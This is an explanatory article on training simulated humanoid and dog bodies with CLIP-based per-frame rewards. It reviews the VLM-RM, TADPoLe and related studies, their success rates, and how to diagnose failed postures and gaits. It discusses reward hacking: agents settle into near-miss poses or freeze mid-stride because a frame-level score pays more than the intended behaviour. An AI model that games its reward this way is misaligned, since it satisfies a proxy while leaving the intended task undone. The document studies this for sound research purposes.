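# Odd poses and behaviors learned from per-frame CLIP rewards in simulated control

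## How a CLIP score becomes a reward for a simulated body

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that later actions earn higher rewards. A person normally writes the formula for the reward. Since 2022, several research groups have tried to replace that formula for simulated robots with scores from CLIP, an existing model that relates images to text. They render a picture of the simulated body at every step, and CLIP scores how well the picture matches a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". This works for some tasks, but in others the body ends up in a posture or position that scores well without doing what the sentence describes. For example, the hands touch when the arms should cross, or a gripper stays beside an object without ever touching it. Several different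 faults can cause this, and a video of the result rarely shows which one did.

### Reinforcement learning in a simulator

The learning program is the agent. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns information about the current state into an action. For a simulated humanoid the state consists of the positions and speeds of the body parts, and the action sets how hard each joint pushes. A physics engine computes the next state, a reward arrives, and the cycle repeats. Training pushes the policy toward a high return, which is the sum

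$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.95, a reward twenty steps away counts about 36% as much as an immediate one.

The usual test bodies range from CartPole (a cart that must keep a pole upright) and MountainCar (a car that must reach the top of a hill) to robot arms and a jointed humanoid in the physics simulator MuJoCo. A reward for CartPole is easy to write because the simulator already stores the pole's angle as a number. A reward for sitting in the lotus position is harder, because someone would have to specify ranges for many joint angles and then find out which loopholes those ranges leave.

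### From caption matching to reward

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One of its two encoders turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length. For each batch of 32,768 pairs, training adjusted both encoders to raise the cosine similarity between each image and its own text and lower it between each image and the other texts in the batch. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The encoders can presumably match images to texts well without representing exactly where a hand is, as long as the other captions in the batch differ in coarser ways.

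Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, turned that similarity into a reward without changing CLIP at all. In their method, VLM-RM, the reward for a state s is

$$R(s) = \frac{\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{v}(s)}{|\mathbf{t}|\,|\mathbf{v}(s)|}$$

Here **t** is the text encoder's embedding of the sentence, **v**(s) is the image encoder's embedding of the picture rendered from state s, and the bars stand for a vector's length. This is a frame-level reward, meaning that each picture's score doesn't depend on earlier pictures.

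The sentence works as a caption, so a command makes a poor prompt. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) compared prompt templates for CLIP rewards and found that the wording strongly affected how well the trained agents performed the actual task. The paper suggests this is because web captions describe a state of affairs, so a description of the finished task should work better than a verb like "open". The humanoid prompts in VLM-RM are all descriptions of this kind.

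Rocamonde and colleagues also offer an optional correction, goal-baseline regularization. It needs a second, neutral sentence, such as "a humanoid robot". Write **g**, **b** and **s** for the embeddings of the goal sentence, the neutral sentence and the picture, each scaled to length 1, and L for the line through **b** and **g**. The reward becomes

$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\alpha\,\text{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g}\|^2$$

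With α = 0, this is the plain CLIP score again, since the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their dot product. With α = 1, only the image's position along the line from neutral to goal counts. Intermediate values give the rest of the image less weight without discarding it, in case the line misses something relevant.

The basic idea is slightly older than VLM-RM. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, used similarity to a goal as a stand-in for reward in a simulated kitchen where a robot arm turned knobs and opened doors. With internet photographs as goals, 60.7% of the 25 frames that CLIP ranked highest showed the finished task. With text goals, only 9.8% did, below the 11.4% expected from picking frames at random. Their policy-learning experiment used photographs as goals.

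In *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022) trained agents from text, using the dot product of CLIP's image and text embeddings as the reward. An agent trained this way learned to balance a double inverted pendulum about as well as one trained on a hand-written reward. The same reward failed when a robot arm had to push, stack or place objects. The researchers got the arm to do these tasks by training a new scorer on automatically generated captions that described where objects were relative to each other.

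### The training loop

VLM-RM runs the sentence through the text encoder once, before training starts. The policy then acts in the simulator, and the program stores each transition (state, action, next state) without a reward. Once it has stored enough transitions (3,200 in the humanoid runs), the program renders the states, CLIP embeds the images as a batch, and each image's similarity to the sentence becomes the reward for its transition. The scored transitions move to a second store, and a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, samples from it to update the policy before the cycle repeats. A humanoid run lasts 10 million steps, in episodes of 100 steps.

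Rocamonde and colleagues trained the policy on the CLIP reward, saved copies along the way, and evaluated the copy that scored highest on the same reward. No one judged how well the policy performed the task until the end.

The researchers also removed CartPole's usual rule that an episode ends when the pole falls. Under that rule, any positive reward, even a meaningless one, teaches the agent to balance the pole, because a longer episode collects more reward. A CLIP-trained agent would therefore have looked successful whatever the CLIP scores were.

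A policy may take joint angles and speeds straight from the simulator, while the scorer receives only pixels. If two different states render to the same picture, they get the same reward, so training can't teach the policy to prefer one to the other. A single frame doesn't show speed, and it may hide a limb behind the torso or leave it unclear whether a gripper is touching a block or hovering in front of it. Mahmoudieh and colleagues needed a second camera to label one object as in front of or behind another, and Rocamonde and colleagues moved the humanoid's camera because its original position made some tasks impossible to judge.

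Conversely, anything visible in the image can change the score, even if it is irrelevant to the task. Cui and colleagues found that the robot's arm disrupted the similarity score when it blocked the view, so they often had to remove it from the image. In MountainCar, agents trained on CLIP scores from the default, abstract rendering failed. After Rocamonde and colleagues gave the mountain and the car realistic textures, without changing the physics, agents reached the goal every time for most settings of α.

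### Measuring success without the scorer

A scorer's reward can be high even when the task is not done, so a claim of success needs a separate measurement. Experiments in this area get ground-truth success from three sources.

Some environments, such as CartPole and MountainCar, have a built-in reward, so researchers can train a policy on CLIP rewards and then evaluate it on the built-in reward, which was not used in training. For robot arms, researchers more often write a success test based on the simulator's true coordinates, so the result does not depend on the camera angle. Mahmoudieh and colleagues counted a push as successful when the centers of two pucks came within a set distance, and a stack as successful when the yellow block lay within horizontal and vertical limits of the red one.

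Postures like the lotus position have to be evaluated with human labels. For each humanoid task in VLM-RM, one rater watched 100 episodes and recorded how much of each the agent spent in the correct pose. An episode succeeded if the agent was in that pose for at least half the steps. The rater used written criteria (for crossed arms, hands that merely touch do not qualify) but was also one of the paper's authors, and Rocamonde and colleagues call the protocol "very basic" and possibly biased. They also labeled single frames to compute EPIC distance, a correlation-based measure of how far the CLIP reward departs from human judgment.

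### Four explanations for a failed run

If a trained agent fails by the ground-truth measure, a wrong frame may be scoring higher than the right one. Mahmoudieh and colleagues found a small example when they scored a series of images, in which a blue object approaches a yellow one, against a sentence about the two being close together. The score rose as the gap narrowed but dipped at the closest image, so an agent that maximized it would stop before reaching that position.

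CLIP may also give right and wrong frames nearly the same score. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect this happens in two humanoid tasks, hands on hips and arms crossed, because both poses look much like ordinary standing. If crossing the arms changes the score less than a slight turn of the torso does, the reward barely guides training toward the pose.

Training can also fail when the scorer is right. In MountainCar with the default rendering, the CLIP score peaked in roughly the right place, but the scores along the way were so badly shaped that training did not get the car up the hill. Reinforcement learning often settles on a mediocre policy even with a perfect reward, so it makes sense to check for a learning failure before blaming CLIP.

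Finally, the body may be unable to do the task. The MuJoCo humanoid has round feet, and Rocamonde and colleagues think standing on one leg may be very hard or even impossible for it. Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *VLM-RM*, a summary of the same work, report that the robot can do it briefly. If so, it fails because it can't hold the pose for half the episode, as the success criterion requires.

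A common machine-learning test can help show whether the optimizer or the objective is at fault. In *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Ng considers a learned helicopter controller that flies worse than a human pilot, and advises scoring both flights with the same objective. If the human flight scores better, the learning algorithm has failed to optimize the objective; otherwise, the objective is wrong. Ng (2022) points out in *Machine Learning Yearning* that the human flight need not be perfect, only better than the learned one.

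For a humanoid, the equivalent is to set the joints to the correct pose by hand, render it with the same camera and textures, and compare its CLIP score with that of the frame the agent settled on.

| Score of the hand-posed frame, against the learned frame | Likely explanation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly lower | A wrong frame outscores the right one | Another sentence, camera or scorer |
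| About the same | The scorer barely separates them | Score many small variations of both poses to see the spread |
| Clearly higher | The learner, or the body | Start episodes in the correct pose, or train on a hand-written reward for it |

A hand-posed body in this comparison can hang in mid-air or pass an arm through its own chest, so a high score doesn't prove that the body could hold the pose, which is why the last row needs a further experiment. A good result also shows only that the scorer correctly ranks the hand-posed frame against the one frame the agent happened to learn. A third posture, worse than either, might outscore both. For a task that involves movement, the comparison has to cover whole episodes instead of single frames.

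Rocamonde and colleagues did something close to this for kneeling by comparing the CLIP scores of frames that a person had labeled as kneeling or not. Those frames came from the agent's own training checkpoints, so the comparison couldn't cover poses the agent never reached. *Reward-Zero* (2026) also tests a scorer apart from any learner, by checking whether the score rises from one stage of a task to the next. Its CLIP score, with a penalty for resemblance to a baseline, rose on 72% of these steps. The best pipeline built on generated captions reached 67% and was about 400 times slower.

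Only the case where a wrong frame outscores the right one is reward hacking in the strict sense. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

J is the expected return under each reward. Let J₁ stand for real success and J₂ for the CLIP score, and let policy π hold a near-miss pose while π′ holds the correct one. If the near miss gets the higher CLIP score, both inequalities are true: J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′). If the learner or the body is at fault, CLIP ranks the two policies correctly and the second inequality fails. When separation is weak, the two scores are nearly tied. A wrong frame that scores slightly higher still satisfies the definition, but so small a lead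 explains little about where training ended up.

Calling a CLIP reward "hackable" in general, though, is not very informative. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability does not determine whether the trained policy is any good. It is more informative to identify which pair of policies in a given run the CLIP reward and the intended reward rank in opposite order.

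*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking differently. Its definition requires a base policy under which the substitute reward correlates with the true one, and hacking occurs when optimizing the substitute leaves true reward below what the base policy earned. This definition is hard to apply to a single posture. A humanoid that flails at random never crosses its arms, so if success is all or nothing, its true reward is always zero. The substitute then has no variation to correlate with, and a near-miss pose that also earns zero is no worse than the flailing. The pairwise definition still applies, because the hand-posed frame supplies the successful behavior that the agent never produced.

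## Humanoid and dog postures that nearly match the sentence

A posture is the easiest kind of goal to judge from a single frame, which can usually show whether the body is in the pose the sentence describes. An agent that finds the pose and holds it should get a high score at every step. If training still ends in the wrong posture, the scorer's inability to remember earlier frames is probably not to blame. Two research groups trained simulated bodies on CLIP scores for sentences about posture and had people judge the results. Their results agree on standing and roughly agree on the lotus position and the splits, but kneeling succeeded in one study and narrowly failed in the other.

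### Eight postures for one humanoid

Rocamonde and colleagues used Humanoid-v4, a standard MuJoCo body. Its usual task is standing up, and the environment has a built-in reward for that, based on the height of the body's center of mass. It has no reward for kneeling or the splits. For each posture, the researchers wrote one sentence, the first they thought of, and trained on the plain CLIP score without goal-baseline regularization. For the three tasks that went badly, they also tried other wordings and training settings, without much improvement.

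| Prompt, after "a humanoid robot" | What the rater required | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| kneeling | Both knees on the floor, no loss of balance, no kneeling in the air | 100% |
| seated down, meditating in the lotus position | Seated, knees on the floor and facing outward, feet facing inward | 100% |
| standing up | Standing without falling | 100% |
| standing up, with both arms raised | Standing with both arms up | 100% |
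| practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits | On the floor in the side splits, legs stretched out | 100% |
| standing up with hands on hips | Standing, both hands at the base of the hips and not on the chest | 64% |
| standing up, with its arms crossed | Standing, arms crossed; hands that only touch do not count | 0% |
| standing up on one leg | Only one leg on the floor, no loss of balance | 0% |

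Each percentage describes a single policy. The researchers trained four runs per task, each from a different random seed, and saved a copy of the policy every 128,000 steps, which gives about 78 copies in a run of 10 million steps and roughly 300 per task. The rater watched 100 episodes of the copy with the highest CLIP reward. A score of 100% therefore means that the selected copy passed every time, and the other three runs may have done worse.

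On the failed tasks, training may have found a better policy that the selection step discarded. If one of the other 300 or so copies did hold its arms crossed, it received less total reward from CLIP than the copy that failed. Nobody reports having watched the other copies.

The rater recorded how many of an episode's 100 steps the agent spent in the correct pose, choosing from 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100. An episode passed if the agent held the pose for at least half the steps, though the threshold is given as "above 50 steps" in a caption in the paper's appendix. Under either rule, an agent that kneels for 75 steps and then falls over still passes.

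A reader commenting on the summary by Lindner and colleagues noticed that the agents usually fall over after reaching the pose. The researchers replied that the policy optimization was at fault. The agent earns a reward at every step, and the CLIP reward typically drops when the body falls, so a policy that stayed up would have earned more. Starting with short episodes and gradually lengthening them made the agents fall less often, but the researchers left this out of the final experiments to show that off-the-shelf algorithms were enough.

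This is a learning failure, since CLIP ranks the frames correctly, and it can occur even in tasks with a 100% success rate. It also makes the failed tasks harder to explain, because an agent that cannot reliably hold a pose CLIP scores highly will do no better at holding one that CLIP barely distinguishes from standing.

### Crossed arms, hands on hips and one leg

The rating rules in the table list specific mistakes, such as kneeling in the air, putting the hands on the chest, and letting the hands touch without crossing the arms. The rater may have written these rules after seeing policies make those mistakes, but Rocamonde and colleagues don't say so. Their project website shows a video for each task with its prompt and success rate but doesn't describe the movement. The written record therefore establishes that the rules excluded the near-miss pose of touching hands without crossed arms,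 but not that a trained agent settled into it.

In their one remark about the behavior, Lindner and colleagues write that the robot can cross its arms briefly but not competently. This is compatible with a 0% success rate, because an agent that crossed its arms for 25 steps in every episode would still have failed all 100 episodes.

The hands-on-hips result differs because the same policy passed in 64 episodes and failed in 36. If CLIP had given a clearly higher score to hands on the chest, the policy would probably have put them there nearly every time. The mixed record fits better with a correct pose that scores only slightly higher than similar poses, or one that the humanoid has trouble holding.

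The other results in the table give some support to the researchers' suspicion that CLIP is at fault in both arm tasks. The same body learned to stand with both arms raised, so it can balance while holding its arms in a prescribed position. Raised arms change the figure's outline a lot, while crossed arms lie mostly in front of the torso and barely change it. If the robot can cross its arms briefly, the joints don't seem to be the obstacle either.

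A small difference in score can lead to the wrong pose even when CLIP ranks the right one first. Suppose that crossing the arms adds *m* to the score at each step, compared with letting them hang. Suppose too that crossing them makes the body less stable, adding a probability *p* of falling at each step, and that a fallen body stays down and scores *d* less than a standing one from then on. A fall then costs γ*d*/(1 − γ) in discounted future reward, so crossing the arms pays only if

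$$p < \frac{m(1-\gamma)}{\gamma d}$$

The humanoid runs used γ = 0.95. With invented but plausible values of *m* = 0.002 and *d* = 0.04, the limit on *p* is about 0.0026, or one extra fall in 380 steps. If crossing the arms led to a fall in more than about a quarter of the 100-step episodes, the agent would get more reward by leaving them at its sides. Soft actor-critic, the learning algorithm, also adds a bonus for varied actions, which further discourages holding a precise pose for a tiny gain.

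So weak separation and an unsteady body can together cause a failure that neither would cause alone. Scoring three frames (arms crossed, arms hanging, body on the floor) would give estimates of *m* and *d*. Rocamonde and colleagues publish scores comparing right and wrong frames only for kneeling, where the agent succeeded.

We can learn very little about CLIP from the failure to stand on one leg. Lindner and colleagues attribute this failure and those on the two arm poses to CLIP's limits, but if the round-footed body can't balance on one leg for 50 steps, an agent trained on a perfect scorer would have failed too.

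Lindner and colleagues also report little evidence of reward hacking in these tasks. In preliminary runs with smaller CLIP models, they saw some behavior that looked like hacking, but it disappeared with larger models. They don't describe the behavior. Their conclusion is hard to check for the arm tasks without CLIP scores for both the correct pose and the learned one.

### Changing the picture without changing the body

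Rocamonde and colleagues' kneeling experiments give the clearest evidence that the scorer can cause a posture to fail, because they varied only how the scene looked. In the original Humanoid-v4 scene, the agent knelt successfully in 36% of episodes. It succeeded in 91% when the body and background had more realistic colors, and in 100% when the camera was moved as well. The original camera travels with the agent, while the new one is fixed and looks slightly down at it.

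Recoloring a scene doesn't change its physics, so the gain of 55 percentage points must have come through the CLIP score, unless the runs happened to differ by that much for other reasons. The 9-point gain from the new camera is less certain, because two training runs can easily differ by that amount. The researchers also didn't test the new camera with the original colors, so the camera might matter more when the colors are poor.

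The researchers suspect that CLIP scores are more useful when a rendered image looks like the photographs CLIP learned from. The MountainCar results are consistent with this. The goal sentence was "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag", and the car reached the goal only after the researchers added textures. With textures and strong regularization, the score followed the slope of the hill, so even a small advance toward the peak tended to raise the reward.

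All eight humanoid tasks in the table used the new colors and the new camera, so the arm poses failed in the best rendering the researchers had. The unrealistic look of the default scene is therefore at most part of what prevents CLIP from rewarding crossed arms. The change that made kneeling work also does not show how realistic a scene has to be for a subtler pose.

### Goal-baseline regularization on the failed poses

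Goal-baseline regularization is the researchers' own remedy for irrelevant image features. The formula is easier to interpret after splitting the image's position into two parts. Draw the line from the embedding of the neutral sentence, "a humanoid robot", to the embedding of the goal sentence, and drop a perpendicular onto it from the embedding of the image. Let *a* be the distance along the line from the foot of that perpendicular to the goal, and *h* the length of the perpendicular itself. Because the two are at right angles, the reward becomes

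$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a^2 + (1-\alpha)^2 h^2\right)$$

An image loses reward for being far from the goal along the line and for being far from the line itself. Raising α reduces only the second penalty, whose weight falls from 1 at α = 0 to 0.64 at α = 0.2 and 0.16 at α = 0.6. If the shade of the floor or the angle of the body moves the embedding away from the line, the image loses less reward at a higher α.

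The correction helps only if the line captures the part of the pose that matters. For crossed arms, the goal sentence adds to the neutral one both that the robot is standing up and that its arms are crossed, so a body that stands with its arms at its sides may already have covered much of the distance to the goal. If the neutral sentence had been "a humanoid robot standing up", the two sentences would have differed only in the arms, but Rocamonde and colleagues used "a humanoid robot" for all eight tasks. Changing α also cannot restore a detail that is missing from the image embedding.

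Regularization had mixed results on easier tasks. It made little difference to CartPole, where the score without it already peaked with the pole upright, and it smoothed the score in MountainCar. For kneeling, it brought the CLIP reward closer to human labels of individual frames, and it helped small CLIP models more than large ones. Most intermediate values of α did better than 0 or 1. Regularization could not raise the kneeling agent's success rate, which was already 100% without it.

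Rocamonde and colleagues then tried the method on the three tasks that had failed, with α at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The agents did about as well as before at 0.2 and worse at the higher values. The researchers suggest that the method may help more with small CLIP models, or that it improved the reward too little to show in a trained agent. They couldn't investigate further because rating the videos took too much human time.

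If sideways noise had been the main obstacle to crossing the arms, reducing its weight should have helped at least a little, but results got worse at higher α. Some of the information in CLIP's embeddings about the arms, or about staying upright, seems to lie off the line, so the correction removed it along with the noise.

### A second humanoid and a dog

Luo, He and colleagues (2024), in *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, repeated some of these tests with other bodies. Their aim was to promote a different scorer, TADPoLe, and they trained agents with VLM-RM for comparison. They used the same CLIP model as the original study, the largest one, so model size can't explain any difference between the two sets of results. (In the original study, agents trained with smaller CLIP models never learned to kneel.)

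TADPoLe replaces CLIP with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Such a model learns to remove noise from images, with a caption as a guide. To score a frame, the program adds random noise ε₀ to the picture and runs the model twice, with the sentence *y* and without it. Each run produces an estimate of the noise. Write ε̂(*y*) for the estimate with the sentence and ε̂ for the one without. The reward combines two quantities:

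$$r_{\text{align}} = \|\hat\epsilon(y) - \hat\epsilon\|^2$$

$$r_{\text{rec}} = \|\hat\epsilon - \epsilon_0\|^2 - \|\hat\epsilon(y) - \epsilon_0\|^2$$

The alignment term is large when the sentence changes the noise estimate a lot, which the researchers expect if the noisy picture still shows traces of what the sentence describes. The reconstruction term, which Luo and colleagues include to favor natural-looking frames, is positive when the sentence brings the estimate closer to the actual noise. The program multiplies the terms by fixed weights, compresses each with a logarithmic function and adds them. Like the CLIP score, this reward scores individual frames, but it comes from a generative model, so its successes are not evidence about CLIP.

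The experiments used the humanoid and the dog from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated control tasks. The researchers gave the scene green grass and a blue sky, and started every episode from the same joint positions. Agents trained for 2 million steps, in 300-step episodes, with TD-MPC, which learns a model of the environment and uses it to plan a few steps ahead. The comparison also included LIV, a CLIP-based scorer further trained on robot demonstration videos, and Text2Reward, which has GPT-3.5 write a reward function as code and uses no images.

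Standing was the only posture with a built-in reward to check against. Averaged over five runs, agents trained on CLIP scores for "a person standing" earned 247 points of this reward, 86% of the 288 earned by agents trained on it directly. TADPoLe reached 254, but the difference between it and CLIP is smaller than the spread between runs. LIV and Text2Reward got about 11 each. According to Luo and colleagues, the built-in reward depends on how straight the spine is, so an odd arm position would hardly affect it.

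For the other postures, the researchers paid 25 anonymous people on the survey platform Prolific to watch a video from each trained agent and say whether it matched the sentence well enough. A posture counted as learned if a majority said yes.

| Sentence | VLM-RM | LIV | Text2Reward | TADPoLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a person in lotus position" | 52% | 28% | 4% | 60% |
| "a person doing splits" | 64% | 88% | 0% | 84% |
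| "a person kneeling" | 48% | 4% | 0% | 64% |
| "a dog standing" | 16% | 0% | 40% | 84% |

The CLIP-trained agent passed on the lotus position with votes from 13 of 25 participants (52%) and failed on kneeling with 12 (48%). If the participants are treated as a random sample, the 95% interval around the kneeling result runs from about 30% to 67%. It would be fairer to call both postures ambiguous than to count one as a success and the other as a failure.

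The standing dog is a much clearer failure. Only 4 of the 25 people accepted the CLIP-trained dog as standing, while 21 accepted the one trained with TADPoLe and 10 accepted the one trained with Text2Reward, which had access to the simulator's own measurements. The votes don't record what the CLIP-trained dog was doing.

The researchers used the same body, learning algorithm and number of steps for every scorer, so this comparison rules out more explanations than the original study could. Given a suitable reward, TD-MPC can teach the dog to stand within 2 million steps. The CLIP reward is therefore the likely cause, and comparing its scores for a correctly posed dog and for the learned posture would help show what was wrong with the reward.

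One plausible reason is that every frame shows a dog. The word "dog" presumably accounts for much of the similarity whatever the animal's posture, and only the rest depends on "standing". Photographs of dogs on the web often show them standing, but their captions rarely include the word, so CLIP may have learned little about what it adds.

LIV is hard to place in a simple ranking of scorers. Its agent barely stood and almost nobody accepted its kneeling, but it received more votes for the splits than any other method. LIV is CLIP trained further on robot videos, and that training evidently affected the score unevenly across postures. Because LIV is no longer the same model as CLIP, its failures shouldn't count against CLIP.

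In a separate question, participants saw the TADPoLe and VLM-RM agents side by side and chose the more natural motion or pose. TADPoLe won 87.5% of the votes for the standing dog, 70.8% for kneeling, and 62.5% each for the lotus position and the splits. These percentages match 21, 17, 15 and 15 votes out of 24. Random choices would produce a result at least as uneven as 15 to 9 nearly a third of the time, so TADPoLe's lead on the lotus position and the splits may be due to chance. Its lead on the dog is too large for chance to be a reasonable explanation.

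A posture can match its sentence and still look unnatural. CLIP's score has no term for natural posture, so a twisted back or a stiff limb lowers the agent's reward only if it makes the picture a worse match for the sentence. TADPoLe's reconstruction term is meant to favor natural postures. Even without such a term, the CLIP-trained agent doing the splits passed the first question with 64% and lost the second by a modest margin, which doesn't suggest that people found it grotesque.

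Luo and colleagues also trained TADPoLe agents on "a person standing with hands on hips" and "a person standing with hands above head", and judged by eye that the hands were in the right places. For hands on hips, the agent learned to stand in the first 1.5 million steps and to place its hands in the last half million. This shows that a score computed from single frames can guide a simulated body to a pose that training with CLIP rewards only partly achieved. The comparison is indirect, though, because they report no CLIP-trained agent for that sentence, the original study used a different body, and no outside judges rated the pose.

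### Why kneeling succeeded in one study and not the other

The two kneeling experiments shared a CLIP model and very little else.

| | Original VLM-RM study | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Body | MuJoCo Humanoid-v4 | DeepMind Control Suite humanoid |
| Learner | Soft actor-critic, with settings tuned on kneeling | TD-MPC, default settings |
| Training | 10 million steps | 2 million steps |
| Episode | 100 steps | 300 steps |
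| Prompt | "a humanoid robot kneeling" | "a person kneeling" |
| Scene | More realistic colors, fixed camera | Green grass and blue sky |
| Policy judged | Highest CLIP reward in four runs | Last one in training |
| Judges | One author, with written rules, 100 episodes | 25 members of the public, one video |

No experiment has varied the differences in the table one at a time. The scene is the only one whose effect on kneeling has been measured, and that effect was large in the original study. Grass and sky are presumably better than a bare simulator, but they aren't the colors Rocamonde and colleagues chose, and the body looks different too. A scene that CLIP interprets less well could result in a doubtful kneel instead of a clean one.

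In the original study, Rocamonde and colleagues also made several reasonable choices that would each tend to raise their kneeling result relative to the re-test's. They chose the learning algorithm's settings in preliminary experiments on kneeling, then used them for all eight postures. They trained their agent for five times as many steps as Luo and colleagues did. They also picked the best of roughly 300 saved policies, whereas Luo and colleagues used the final one, even if an earlier one had knelt better.

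Training length probably isn't the whole explanation, since TADPoLe trained the same body for 2 million steps and 16 of the 25 judges agreed that it knelt. Training length may still have mattered for CLIP. The TADPoLe agent first went down on all fours and only later got up onto one knee. If the CLIP score gives an agent less incentive to move from one of these positions to the next, it could run out of training steps before it kneels.

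The original rules required both knees on the floor, so a body on one knee, like the TADPoLe agent that won 64% of the votes, would have failed. Members of the public answered a looser question, whether the video matched the sentence, and many people would call either posture kneeling. They might also have rejected a body that had both knees on the floor but leaned at a strange angle or fell over in the second half of the video.

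Prompt wording may also have contributed. The simulated body looks more like a robot or a mannequin than a person, so "a humanoid robot" could describe every frame more closely. Using that phrase wouldn't by itself change which posture scores best, because it would raise all the scores together. The wording would matter if CLIP associates "a person kneeling" with details the simulator can't supply, such as clothing or a church pew, because the agent would then be optimizing for small, irrelevant variations in the picture.

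The kneeling result in the re-test was decided by one vote, so it is weak evidence that CLIP fails at this posture, and the standing dog deserves more weight. The original kneeling videos are public, and part of the disagreement could easily be settled by asking 25 strangers the same question about them. If they accepted those videos almost unanimously, the judging could be ruled out as an explanation, leaving the scene, the body and the training to investigate.

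## Why a per-frame score pays for freezing instead of walking

A single frame doesn't show speed, so a body stopped in mid-stride can score as well as one that is walking. The total score over an episode is highest when the agent finds the best-scoring frame it can hold and stays there. This completes the task for kneeling, standing and the splits, which are postures a body can reach and then hold, but walking requires continued movement, and the agent is rewarded for freezing partway through a step instead.

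A steady gait repeats a cycle of frames, so over a long episode its average reward per step approaches the average score of those frames. That average can't exceed the score of the best frame. If the body can hold the pose in that frame, freezing there scores at least as well as walking, and better unless every frame in the cycle scores the same.

In an example with invented numbers, a humanoid starts upright, in a frame that scores 0.20 against the prompt "a person walking". When it walks, it alternates between a long stride that scores 0.24 and a moment when its legs pass each other, which looks like standing and scores 0.20. Over 300 steps, the gait earns 150 × 0.24 + 150 × 0.20 = 66. If the humanoid takes the first stride and then freezes, it earns 300 × 0.24 = 72. Freezing still earns more with discounting. At γ = 0.99, the frozen stride earns 22.8 and the gait earns 20.9.

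The result depends on whether the body can hold the stride. If the best pose it can hold scores only 0.21, staying still earns 63 and walking earns more. A long stride with both feet on the floor is probably easy to hold. A runner can't hold a pose with both feet off the ground, so "running" may do more to keep an agent moving, although hopping on the spot could produce similar frames.

Without discounting, the order of the frames doesn't affect the sum of their scores, so a gait earns the same total reward played backwards as forwards. Luo and colleagues make the related point that a text-to-image model can't be expected to teach an agent about speed or, in some cases, direction.

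This argument doesn't depend on how CLIP works. It applies to any reward computed from one frame at a time, including one with goal-baseline regularization. But it only identifies the policy with the highest return, which training may not find, so it doesn't explain the failure of an agent that never gets off the floor.

### Walking with LIV and ViCLIP

Luo and colleagues tested walking on the humanoid and dog from their posture experiments. They didn't train a walking agent on CLIP itself, so LIV was the only model in the comparison that scored single frames. In place of CLIP they used ViCLIP, a video-text model fine-tuned from a CLIP model. ViCLIP encodes eight frames together, and the reward is again the cosine similarity to the sentence. For their own method, Video-TADPoLe, they replaced Stable Diffusion with a text-to-video generator, which scores short windows of frames.

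The table shows each agent's reward under the simulator's own walking formula and whether most of the 25 viewers agreed that its video matched the sentence.

| Trained on | Humanoid: true reward | Accepted as walking | Dog: true reward | Accepted as walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIV | 0.65 | No | 16.86 | No |
| Text2Reward | 3.35 | No | 63.15 | No |
| ViCLIP | 25.51 | Yes | 14.67 | No |
| Video-TADPoLe | 145.60 | Yes | 60.20 | Yes |
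| The true reward | 275.06 | Yes | 280.07 | Yes |

The dog trained on ViCLIP learned to strike one pose and hold it indefinitely. The argument about averages predicts this behavior, but ViCLIP scores eight frames at once, so a short video window didn't prevent freezing.

The same argument applies when a video model scores eight-frame windows instead of single frames. A simulated dog that holds a mid-stride pose produces a window of eight identical frames, and it can repeat that window forever. Video scoring removes the incentive to freeze only if real walking gets a higher average score than the best motionless window. Eight frames may cover only part of a stride, and clumsy early attempts at walking may score lower than a well-posed standstill.

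The humanoid trained on ViCLIP did take steps, but sideways and with an unnaturally lopsided posture. Most viewers still accepted it as "a person walking", although on average it earned less than a tenth of the reward earned by the agent trained on the true reward. Its results varied widely over five runs, with a mean of 25.51 and a standard deviation of 40.45. Since the walking reward is never negative, one run must have earned most of the total. When viewers compared the two methods' videos, 84% found Video-TADPoLe's humanoid more natural than ViCLIP's, and 76% found its dog more natural.

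LIV's results are harder to interpret. Its dog earned 16.86, close to the 14.67 of the dog that held one pose, so it may also have been standing still, though a collapsed dog might earn a similar amount. LIV's humanoid barely managed to stand when standing was the task, so when it earned 0.65 for walking, it was more likely lying on the floor than frozen in mid-stride. Luo and colleagues say only that the LIV agents failed to learn meaningful behaviors.

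The way the score is scaled can also cause a low walking reward. In a separate comparison, removing only the logarithmic compression that Luo and colleagues normally apply cut the reward of Video-TADPoLe's humanoid from 226 to less than 5. They also tuned their own method by trying windows of one, two, four and eight frames and reporting the best for each task, while ViCLIP kept its standard eight frames. The walking results therefore show that a contrastive video score can lead to a frozen pose, but they are weak evidence about how often this happens.

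### Single-image scores when the data already contains walking

Training can also fail because the agent never discovers how to walk. *GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) largely removed that explanation by using offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from stored experience and doesn't act in the simulator during training. The data for the walker, a flat two-legged figure, held 2.5 million observations. A fifth came from an agent learning to walk, a fifth from one learning to run, and a fifth from one learning to stand.

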